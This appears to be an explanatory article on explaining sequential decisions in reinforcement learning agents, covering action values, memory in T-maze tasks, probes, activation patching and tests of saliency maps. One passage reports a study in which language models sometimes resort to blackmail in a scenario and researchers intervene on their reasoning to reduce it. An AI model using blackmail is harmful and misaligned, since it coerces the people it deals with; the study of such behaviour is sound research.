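# Explaining sequential decision-making in trained reinforcement learning agents

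## Agents, policies and the questions an explanation answers

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a board game, a simulated building, a web browser), receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Nobody writes the rule it ends up following. In most current agents, that rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, and a person can read every weight without learning why the agent took a particular action.

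Explainable reinforcement learning studies how to explain the decisions of trained agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers. Some of the field's tools come from work on classifiers, which take one input and give one answer. An agent is harder to explain because it makes a sequence of choices, and the reason for one may lie in an observation fifty steps earlier or a reward fifty steps later.

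### States, returns and policies

In a small example maze, a lamp beside the start shines green or red with equal probability, and the agent can see it only on its first step. A corridor three squares wide leads from the start to a junction. The exit is at the end of the left arm if the lamp was green and the right arm if it was red, and the other arm is a dead end. The agent receives a reward of 10 for entering the exit and 0 for entering the dead end, and either one ends the run. The agent sees only the squares next to its own.

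The *state* is the full situation, here the agent's position and which arm holds the exit. The *observation* is the part of the state the agent receives, here the neighbouring squares. At each time step *t*, the agent takes an *action* (one move), the environment enters a new state, and the agent gets a *reward* *r<sub>t</sub>*. A *trajectory* is the full record of observations, actions and rewards in one run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step on. Later rewards are usually discounted, which means each is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

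A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes and remembers into an action, or into probabilities of actions. The *action value* *Q* is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a discounted sum, which written out term by term is

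$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{t+2}+\cdots\;\big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\,\big]$$

where the expectation 𝔼 averages over chance, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices. Set γ at 0.9 and put the agent at the junction after a green lamp, with a policy that picks the correct arm at the junction and, once in either arm, walks on to its end. Turning left brings the 10 on the third move, so its value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Turning right is worth 0, because the policy then carries on to the dead end. Stepping back into the corridor and then resuming the policy costs two extra moves, which leaves 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6.

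These values follow from the policy and the maze, but the agent itself may not compute them. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides the main algorithms into value-based methods, where the agent estimates *Q* and takes the action with the highest estimate, and policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards. So "it turned left because left was worth more" describes a real step in a value-based agent's decision, but may not describe anything inside a policy-based agent.

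An environment is fully observable if the observation reveals the whole state. The maze is partially observable because an agent that walks down the middle of the corridor sees the same squares at the junction whichever colour the lamp was. A feedforward network, which computes its output from the current input alone, must treat both cases alike. It picks the correct arm half the time, and either turn has an expected return of 4.05. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an agent in this position can often do better by remembering some history.

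One remedy is to feed the network a stack of recent observations. Another is to use a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations, called its *recurrent state*, from one time step to the next. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, added a recurrent layer to a network that plays Atari games by estimating action values. Their agent saw only one frame at a time but matched the original network's performance on both the standard games and versions with a flickering screen. They found no systematic advantage over stacked frames in learning to play, though the recurrent network adapted better when the quality of the observations changed after training. An ideal memory would hold a *belief state*, the probability of each possible hidden situation given the history so far.

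Agents also differ in whether they have a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. A model-based agent can use its model to try out actions before taking them. A model-free agent is not given such a model or explicitly trained to learn one, but its network may still have learned some way to predict the consequences of actions.

### What people ask of an agent

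Suppose the lamp shone green and the agent, now at the junction, turns left. Five questions about that one moment have five different answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it turn left? | It was at the junction, the lamp had been green, the left arm was open, the exit pays 10: a list with no obvious end. |
| Why left and not right, or not back? | Not right, because the lamp was green. Not back, because the detour brings the same 10 two steps later. |
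| What will it do next? | Walk two more squares along the left arm. |
| What does it remember? | The colour of the lamp, or perhaps only which way to turn. |
| What is it aiming at? | The exit, or perhaps a doormat that lay in front of the exit in every training maze. |

In the second row, a vague "why" becomes answerable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences, argues that people always explain an event relative to another that did not happen. They answer "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. The lamp's colour explains why the agent went left rather than right, but has no bearing on why it went left rather than back. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an everyday example, in which thirst explains why someone drank water rather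 than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The foil can also be an entire policy. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) lets a user ask why the agent follows its learned policy instead of another policy the user has in mind.

A common way to explain why an agent took one action rather than another (the foil) is to suppose that it had taken the foil and look for what would have gone worse. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that a vehicle took road A to save time, because the other route would have taken longer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) applies a similar idea to an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, comparing the chain of effects from building supply depots with the chain from building barracks. But *Contrastive Explanations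 of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) objects that the StarCraft II method's answers to a plain "why this action?" are closer to justifications, because they show that the action serves the goal but not why the agent decided on it. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond that method. A good consequence can be cited afterwards to justify an action, but it explains the decision only if something in the agent, or in the training that shaped it, responded to that consequence.

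The values an agent assigns to actions can't always answer "why this one and not that one?" *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) describes a taxi-driving agent whose two best actions had equal value but led to different expected routes. "What will it do next?" still has a definite answer in that case.

Which of these questions people ask most depends on what they are looking at. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* cites a finding that over 70% of the questions people asked when assessing an agent were "what" questions, with "why" questions second. It contrasts this with users looking at a finished plan, who mostly ask why it contains certain actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), citing older work, ranks "why" and "why not" questions first.

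Surveys of the field mostly sort methods by what they explain, but there is no standard scheme. Saulières separates explanations of a whole policy, a sequence of interactions and a single action, and subdivides these by how the method produces them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has one category for the features behind an action, one for the training experience and the components of the task, and one for long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that some methods fit two of these categories, and sort by agent model, reward, state and task instead. Cheng and colleagues sort by observation features, critical steps, influential training data and inherently readable policies. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) makes a distinction that applies across these schemes, between interpretability as a property of the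 model and explanation as an operation performed afterwards.

### Predicting an agent and explaining it

An explanation answers a "why" question, whereas a prediction states what the agent will do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes this sense of explanation from the philosophy of science. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

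An explanation can predict an agent's behaviour very well and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose the agent in the maze learns to move to the left wall of the corridor when it sees green and to the right wall when it sees red, then turns at the junction towards whichever wall it is beside. The explanation "it remembers the lamp and turns accordingly" predicts every turn in every ordinary run, but it is false, because this strategy needs no memory and a feedforward network could carry it out. The lamp causes the turn by way of the agent's position, so if the agent is moved to the other wall halfway along the corridor, it turns the wrong way.

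Even an explanation that is useful to people can be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, yet every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

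*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models that explain their own answers, does not draw so sharp a line. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. In the test, an observer sees the model's answer with and without the explanation and predicts how the model will answer a slightly altered question. The explanation passes if it improves the predictions. The result depends heavily on which inputs count as related. The memory explanation passes if they are just more runs of the same maze, but fails, as it should, if they include runs with the agent moved to the other wall.

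Agents can differ in ways that no choice of inputs will reveal. One agent might store "green" at the lamp and convert it to "left" at the junction, while another chooses "left" at the lamp and stores that. They behave identically everywhere in this maze, so predictions of behaviour cannot distinguish them, but they decide at different times. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, a description of one agent is behaviourally faithful to the other, because the outputs agree, but not explanatorily faithful. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate activations implied by the explanation to match the network's own at each layer. In a recurrent agent, they would also have to match at each time step. This stricter standard is the better one for questions about memory or plans, though it is far harder to check.

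Researchers fall back on proxies for faithfulness. A common one in reinforcement learning, according to Cheng and colleagues, is to remove the features or steps that an explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops, and then to remove the others and see whether it stays steady. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

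### Probes and interventions

Two tools do most of the work of looking inside. A *linear probe* tests whether a network's activations contain a given piece of information. Run the agent through the maze many times, and halfway down the corridor record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers **h**. Label each record with the property of interest, say the lamp's colour. Then, leaving the agent itself untouched, train a linear classifier on these pairs:

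$$P(\text{green}\mid \mathbf{h})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

The probe learns one weight per activation (**w**) and a constant (*b*), and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe should be judged by its accuracy on whole runs held out from training, since neighbouring steps of the same run are nearly identical. It is linear because a powerful classifier could compute the property from other information in **h**, while a linear one can do little more than read off what the network already represents explicitly.

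The score means little without a baseline. Guessing gives 50% here, but a more informative baseline is a second linear probe trained on the raw observation with the same labels. If the agent walks down the middle of the corridor, this baseline also scores 50%, and a score of 95% from the recurrent state would show that the network retains information that is no longer in view. If the agent hugs a wall, the baseline gets every label right too, so the first probe's success is not evidence of memory. A probe on a copy of the network with random weights is another useful check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the finding that a method whose output stays the same when the weights are randomized explains nothing about the model, and argues that a useful check must be able to refute the explanation.

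An *intervention* is a deliberate change made to see how it affects the agent's behaviour. The experimenter can change the input (recolour the lamp), the environment (move the agent to the other wall), the weights or the activations. *Activation patching* is an intervention on activations. For example, the experimenter records a run with a red lamp and saves the recurrent state from its tenth step, then starts a second run with a green lamp and replaces the recurrent state at its tenth step with the saved one. The agent's surroundings do not change. If the agent now turns right, as it did in the red run, the saved state carried the information that determined the turn. As a control, the experimenter patches in the state from another green run, which should change nothing.

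The effect can be partial. If the probability of turning left is 0.98 in the green run, 0.02 in the red run and 0.26 after the patch, the patch has covered 0.72 of the 0.96 difference between the runs, or three quarters. Overwriting the whole recurrent state is crude because it replaces all the information stored there, so the natural next step is to patch fewer activations, or only the direction that the probe found. Patching can also mislead. Mixing activations from two runs can put the network in a condition it never meets in normal use, and the resulting behaviour may be a malfunction. A null result is weak evidence too, because a network that stores the colour in two places may behave the same when only one is overwritten.

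A probe is a classifier added by the experimenter, so its success shows that the experimenter can recover the colour from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Testing that requires a patch. If the wall-hugging agent has a recurrent network, it may well keep a trace of the lamp until the junction, where a probe would easily find it. If that trace is replaced with one from a red run, the agent still turns left, because its choice depends on the wall. The raw-observation baseline would have raised suspicion in this case, but it gives no such warning when the activations hold information that is absent from the current view and that no later computation uses. Only an intervention can then show that the information is unused.

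## Why dependence on time makes explanation harder

An agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which presents a method for explaining agents that take images as input, gives three reasons why an agent's decisions are harder to explain than a classifier's: the agent's actions are not isolated from one another, nobody supplied a correct strategy for it to learn, and it has no direct counterpart to a classifier's training set.

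Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that explaining sequences raises problems that explaining a single decision doesn't. Their overview grew out of a Dagstuhl seminar in September 2024. The seminar's report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by the same five organisers, lists what sets sequences apart. Time brings in whole trajectories, key events, and reasons in both the past and the future. Goals extend over many steps and may split into subgoals. Sequences of decisions are more complex than single ones. It is hard to assign credit for a result to earlier actions, and experimenters can't easily sample the states that interest them.

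The seminar's reinforcement learning group tested its definition of sequential decision-making on a gambler choosing among slot machines. If the odds drift, the gambler has to track the change, and the group agreed that this fits the definition. If the odds are fixed, there is no changing state to track, so the problem lacks the structure that makes sequences distinctive.

The seminar dealt mainly with what to tell people. Checking whether an explanation is true raises two further difficulties. An agent may store the same information in several places or recompute it, and an intervention may put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training. More runs or more computing would remove some of these difficulties, but others would remain even in principle.

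### A corridor with one cue

A simpler version of the maze shows all of this. At step 1 the agent sees a cue, "left" or "right" with equal probability. At steps 2 to 9 it sees eight identical blank squares, and at step 10 it reaches a junction that looks the same in every run. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn 0, without discounting. The corridor is one square wide, so the agent can't store the cue in its position and has to carry it in its recurrent state. Researchers call this kind of task a T-maze. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) credits it to Bakker, who introduced it to study long-term dependencies in recurrent agents, and *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) uses a version with the same rewards.

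A fully trained agent walks forward nine times, then turns in the direction given by an earlier cue and earns a reward of 1. If we replace its recurrent state between steps 5 and 6 with a neutral one that holds no trace of the cue, the agent still walks forward at step 6, where it sees only a blank square. But at step 10 it has no information about which way to turn, so it turns correctly half the time and its expected return falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Someone who checked only the next action would wrongly conclude that the memory was irrelevant.

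An intervention can affect the agent's next action, the rest of the trajectory, or the return, and we can infer little about the other effects from measuring one of them.

| Intervention | Next action | Rest of the run | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory once, after step 5 | Unchanged | Wrong arm in half the runs | Falls from 1 to 0.5 |
| The same, where both arms pay 1 | Unchanged | Other arm in half the runs | Stays at 1 |
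| Force one step back at step 5 | Changed | Two steps longer | Stays at 1 |
| Cue on every corridor square, erase once after step 5 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stays at 1 |
| Cue on every corridor square, erase before every later step | Unchanged | Wrong arm in half the runs | Falls from 1 to 0.5 |

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example with the same structure as the second row. An agent crossing a city turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, but both routes are equally short. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to the agent's performance, so why an agent acts as it does and what helps it do well need separate tests.

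In the last two rows, the cue is visible at steps 1 to 9 but not at the junction. A *one-step intervention* makes a change once and then lets the agent run on. After a change at step 5, the agent sees the cue again at step 6 and rewrites its memory. A *sustained intervention* repeats the change at every step, including the step into the junction, so the agent has no chance to restore its memory. The one-step result shows that the agent can do without the state it held at step 5, but it still needs memory to carry the cue from the last corridor square to the junction.

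### Reasons in the past

At the junction, the agent receives the same observation in two runs but turns left in one and right in the other, so nothing in the observation can explain the difference. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an observation affects the agent's output, might highlight the two openings. The agent needs to see them, but they don't explain why it goes left rather than right. The maps from the two runs may even differ, because the network combines the same observation with different recurrent states. That difference comes from the agent's memory, which the maps leave out.

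The obvious remedy is to attribute an action to past states as well as the current one. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each feature of a past state a weight for its impact on the current action. In the corridor, all the weight that past states receive for the turn should go to the cue at step 1, and none to the eight blank squares.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, condense such weights into one number, the average distance that a policy looks back:

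$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here *T* is the last step, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the average size of the derivatives of the policy's later outputs with respect to the observation at step *t*. In an ideal corridor agent, the cue is the only observation that affects a later action, so the reading is 10 − 1 = 9. On a task where the agent must output the observation from exactly *k* steps earlier, the average readings for four types of trained network ranged from 8.4 to 12.3 at *k* = 1 and from 12.2 to 16.7 at *k* = 10. The readings tend to rise with the true distance, but a reading above 8 is a poor estimate when the task requires looking back only one step. Part of the excess may reflect real dependence, since a network can respond to old observations that don't help it do the task.

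A method that considers only the current observation cannot account for the influence of earlier ones, however much computation it uses. Given the whole history, the policy is an ordinary function with a longer input, and explaining its output is much like explaining a classification. However, the computation required can grow quickly with the length of the history. Testing every subset of ten observations means testing 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and for a hundred observations the number is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

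### Reasons in the future

Walking forward at step 5 is worthwhile only because of a reward that comes five steps later, and only if the agent also turns correctly. Nothing about the blank square itself gives the agent a reason to walk forward. Baier and colleagues object that feature attribution may reveal which features influenced an action, but doesn't clarify how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

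The action value includes the future but compresses it too much. At step 5, walking forward is worth 1 whichever cue the agent saw. Stepping back is also worth 1, because without discounting, a delay doesn't lower the value. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that a single value obscures when things happen, so they describe an action by its expected future outcomes instead. For the corridor agent, this description could show that the reward arrives at step 10 if the agent walks forward and at step 12 if it steps back.

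With a simulator and enough compute, an experimenter can estimate what follows from an action as precisely as needed. After the erasure, each run returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average has a standard error of 0.05 over 100 runs and 0.005 over 10,000. But more runs can't show whether the agent anticipated the junction, because an agent that had only learned to walk forward on blank squares would behave the same way in them. To find that out, the experimenter has to examine or alter the network, or find situations in which an agent that anticipates the junction would act differently from one that doesn't.

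Baier and colleagues add that an agent, unlike a classifier, usually decides and executes in separate stages. Events that the agent's model left out may intervene, and the agent may change its plan. An account of why it set off towards the left arm can therefore be accurate even if it ends up in the right one, but the change of plan needs its own explanation.

### Actions that determine what comes next

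Suppose an experimenter forces the corridor agent to take one step back at step 5. If the agent then chooses its own actions, it walks the extra distance and still earns 1. If the experimenter instead makes it repeat its later actions from the original run, it is two squares short of the junction at step 10, turns into a wall and earns nothing. The step back therefore reduces the return by 0 or 1, depending on whether the later actions can respond to it. Either convention is valid, but researchers have to state which one they use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), for example, attributes return to the features of one state while holding behaviour at all other states fixed.

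Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split an action's effect by how it reaches the outcome. In their simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant's recommendation at step 10, the estimated probability of success would have been 82%. To find how much of this comes through later decisions, they keep the original action at step 10 but make both parties act afterwards as they would have after an override. That alone accounts for 37.4 of the 82 percentage points. They attribute the remaining 44.6 to the override's influence on the patient's state.

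If we measure the second part by freezing the later decisions instead, the two parts need not add up to the total effect. In the corridor, suppose that bumping into a wall is harmless and the run continues until the agent enters an arm or runs out of prescribed actions. If the agent skips the step back but replays the later actions from the step-back run, it bumps into the end wall twice and then turns correctly, so the effect is 0. Freezing the later actions after the step back gives an effect of −1. The two parts therefore add up to −1, while the total effect is 0.

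Tracing every route from an action to the outcome can take a lot of computation, because there can be exponentially many routes. A more fundamental problem is that recorded runs may not determine what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each arm of the T-maze has a door that is open half the time, and the agent sees only the door it tries. It turns left and finds the door shut. If one coin toss opens or shuts both doors together, the right-hand door would also have been shut, but if the toss opens exactly one door, it would have been open. Both mechanisms produce the same statistics, so no number of recorded runs can distinguish them. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that such counterfactuals need assumptions beyond the observations, and their method makes some about how chance enters the system. An experimenter with access to the simulator's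 code can read off the mechanism and replay the run with the same coin toss, which is impossible with only a log of real events.

Because the agent's own actions determine which states it reaches, an experimenter also has to choose which states to explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) advises against drawing them at random, because many random states are unreachable and tell the user little. Its method uses a separate exploration policy to reach unusual states, then shows how the agent behaves from there. The same dependence undermines simple policies trained to imitate an agent, since an early mistake can lead to states where they imitate it even less accurately.

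### Information stored twice or recomputed

In the corridor with repeated cues, the agent restores an erased memory by looking at the wall. Language-model agents similarly recover information by running commands on a computer. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent saw an error message that the experimenters then either kept in view or hid. The agent acted directly on the message in all nine trials where it stayed visible, but ran another command and got the same error again in all nine where it was hidden. Unlike the erasure in the blank corridor, hiding the message changed the agent's next action, but the agent recovered the information one step later.

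Erasing information at one step therefore measures only the loss that the agent fails to recover. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a larger test on agents that save notes to files because the text they are working from gets replaced during a long task. Blanking the notes just after the first replacement cut average success across four environments by 14.1 percentage points, and success in a shopping environment by 29.4 points. Substituting notes from another task in the same environment cut the average by 11.5 points. The agents may have relied on their notes more than these drops indicate, since they could make up some of the loss by working through the material again.

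An intervention can be repeated without being sustained. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted wrong continuations into a model's written reasoning on logic problems one to five times, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between insertions. Accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 98.3%. The model could correct the error in each of those paragraphs, just as erasing the corridor agent's memory at every other square would be harmless if the erasures skipped the last square before the junction.

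*μVLA* (2026) tests two sustained interventions on a robot policy that must remember the colour of a cube after it disappears. One replaces the memory with random noise before every pass through the network, and the other freezes it at its first value. In the blank corridor, noise would leave the agent guessing, with an average return of at most 0.5, while a frozen memory would already contain the cue and could still produce a return of 1. Using both interventions helps to distinguish an agent that needs a memory from one that needs to keep updating it.

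Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also use a sustained intervention. At every step, they rebuild the recurrent state from only the last *m* observations and see how large *m* must be for the agent to do well. In the blank corridor, the agent loses the cue if *m* is less than ten. With a cue on every square, two observations are enough, even if the agent normally relies on what it saw at step 1. The test therefore measures how much history is enough, which may be less than the agent uses.

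With written reasoning, the choice between one-step and sustained interventions can reverse a conclusion. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed single sentences from the reasoning of four language models in a scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail, and had each model continue from that point 100 times. The removed idea often came back later. By a measure that ignored this, all categories of sentence looked about equally important. When the researchers counted only continuations where the idea stayed absent, sentences that formulate a plan stood out. This is some evidence that the plans matter, but the selection may exaggerate their importance. A model that commits blackmail has usually written down a plan first, so discarding continuations that contain the plan also discards many that end in blackmail.

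Finding every copy of a piece of information is difficult mostly because it takes so many tests. An experimenter who erases one place at a time will miss a cue stored in two, and the number of combinations to test doubles with each additional place. Even after a complete search, if either copy alone would have been enough to produce the turn, no further fact determines how to divide the credit between them. Some attribution methods divide it equally, which is a reasonable convention.

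### Interventions outside the agent's experience

The return of 0.5 in the corridor assumes that an agent with an empty memory still walks to the junction and guesses. In training, the agent always carried one cue or the other by step 5, so it never encountered a state with neither, and it might instead stop in the corridor and earn nothing. An agent that reaches the junction and turns without any information about the cue has an expected return of exactly 0.5, so an average well below that means the erasure did something other than remove the cue.

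Most tasks have no such benchmark. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the current observation contains almost everything it needs. Yet when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent state from that observation alone, some of their networks performed worse. They attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the network received inputs unlike those in training, and add that agents trained on full histories had adapted to using the second-to-last observation as well. The drop in performance could mean either that the intervention caused a malfunction or that it exposed a real dependence on the earlier observation, which the task never required.

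The same procedure sometimes improved performance. On the task of repeating an observation from ten steps earlier, a larger network scored 0.561 when it ran normally and 0.979 when the researchers rebuilt its state from a window of 18 observations. Discarding history is unlikely to help by itself, so the rebuilding probably also changed something else, perhaps by clearing accumulated errors. A fall in performance under this test may likewise have causes besides the missing observations.

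Unfamiliar interventions can also make a cause look weaker than it is. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences into a model's reasoning that expressed things such as doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts had effects clustered near zero. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the adjacent reasoning in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model generated.

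Tools for studying an agent can also fail outside familiar conditions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines how much task-relevant information remains in drones' recurrent state 15 to 60 steps after they regain control from an interruption. A linear probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do badly on interrupted ones either because the information is gone or because the network now encodes it differently. The study therefore fits separate probes to the interrupted flights. If a new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the recurrent state still contains the information.

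For the corridor agent, the cleanest intervention is activation patching from a run with the opposite cue, because the agent has often been in that recurrent state at that square. Patching can show why the agent went left rather than right, and collecting enough suitable states takes only time and compute. Asking what the agent would do with no memory of the cue is different, because its training never determined that behavior, and replacing the recurrent state with zeros, noise or an average of past states may give different results. Occasionally erasing the memory during training would determine the behavior, but only for the agent produced by that training.

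## Which inputs and which moments changed the choice

To find out how important something was to a decision, a researcher changes it and measures what happens. The answer depends on what the researcher changes, what takes its place, and which result the researcher measures. In the maze with the lamp, switching the lamp from green to red makes the agent turn right instead of left, so the colour is decisive for the action. But the correct turn is worth 8.1 whichever colour the lamp shows, so the colour makes no difference to the return. A slightly brighter green would presumably change nothing at all. In symbols, the importance of part *i* of an input *x* is

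$$I_i=d\big(f(x),\,f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

where *f* is the result of interest, *x*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the input with part *i* replaced, and *d* measures the difference. The part can be a region of the screen, a time step or a group of training runs.

### Blurring parts of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. Each agent has a recurrent network that receives one frame at a time, 80 pixels square, and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. To score the region around pixel (*i*, *j*) at time *t*, the researchers make a blurred copy *A* of the frame *I<sub>t</sub>* and blend it into the original around that pixel:

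$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and *M* is a mask that is strongest at (*i*, *j*) and fades out over several pixels. They run the network again with the altered frame, leave all earlier frames as they were, and compare the outputs:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\|^2$$

The symbol π<sub>u</sub> stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities, and *I′* is the sequence with the altered frame at the end. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction takes 16 × 16 = 256 extra passes through the network per frame. The researchers enlarge the resulting grid and overlay it on the frame in colour. A second map shows the squared change in the estimated return instead.

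They chose a blur because a grey square would add edges that were not in the game. An older method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. It takes little compute and is precisely defined, but they found its maps hard to read, because the pixel changes it is based on need not correspond to anything in a real image.

To check their maps against a known answer, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would probably make. They trained some networks to predict the expert's moves with these hints and others with random hints. All of them played at or above human level, and the researchers could not distinguish the two groups by watching them play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps distinguished the groups by showing that the networks with real hints depended heavily on the hint pixels. So the method can detect a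 strong dependence on one small region.

Low saliency is harder to interpret. In Pong, one agent often won with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to watch it. Another likely reason is that the method blurs only the current frame. The agent's recurrent state still carries information from earlier frames, which may be enough to work out where the ball is now. Low saliency on the ball would then mean only that the current frame added little information about it.

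The researchers also shrank part of the recurrent state by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Testing explanations based on saliency maps

A saliency map shows which regions affect the output, and people then add their own explanation of why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often anyone tests these explanations. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence, all from 11 of the papers. All 46 equated the salient regions with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. One of those experiments only collected more maps from repeated runs, while the other two changed the game.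 In one of these, after maps suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, the experimenters added an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent followed its old path and left the pellet.

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions on a game into three kinds. A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the whole scene. A *fat-hand* intervention changes both the state and that concept, such as teleporting the player. Saliency methods mostly use distortions, which produce images the game could never generate, so the network's response to them may mean little. The researchers tested three popular kinds of explanation by changing the game itself, using a version of Atari whose state they could set directly.

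The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often cut a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks quickly. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball left along with the bricks, but the original pattern still did not reappear around the tunnel.

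This result rules out the claim that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. It may have encountered few or no tunnels elsewhere during training, even though the game could produce them.

Their other two studies used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of where it was on its route. To test this, the researchers changed the display in four ways:

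- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The experiment averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, mostly because the agent died earlier, and unordered scores were especially harmful. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course throughout. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.041 to 0.274 for saliency maps made by hiding whole objects.

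The maps correctly showed here that the display affected how the agent played, but they could not show which changes to the score would make it play worse. An agent that plays well only if the score rises and an agent that has memorised an action for each score could produce much the same map.

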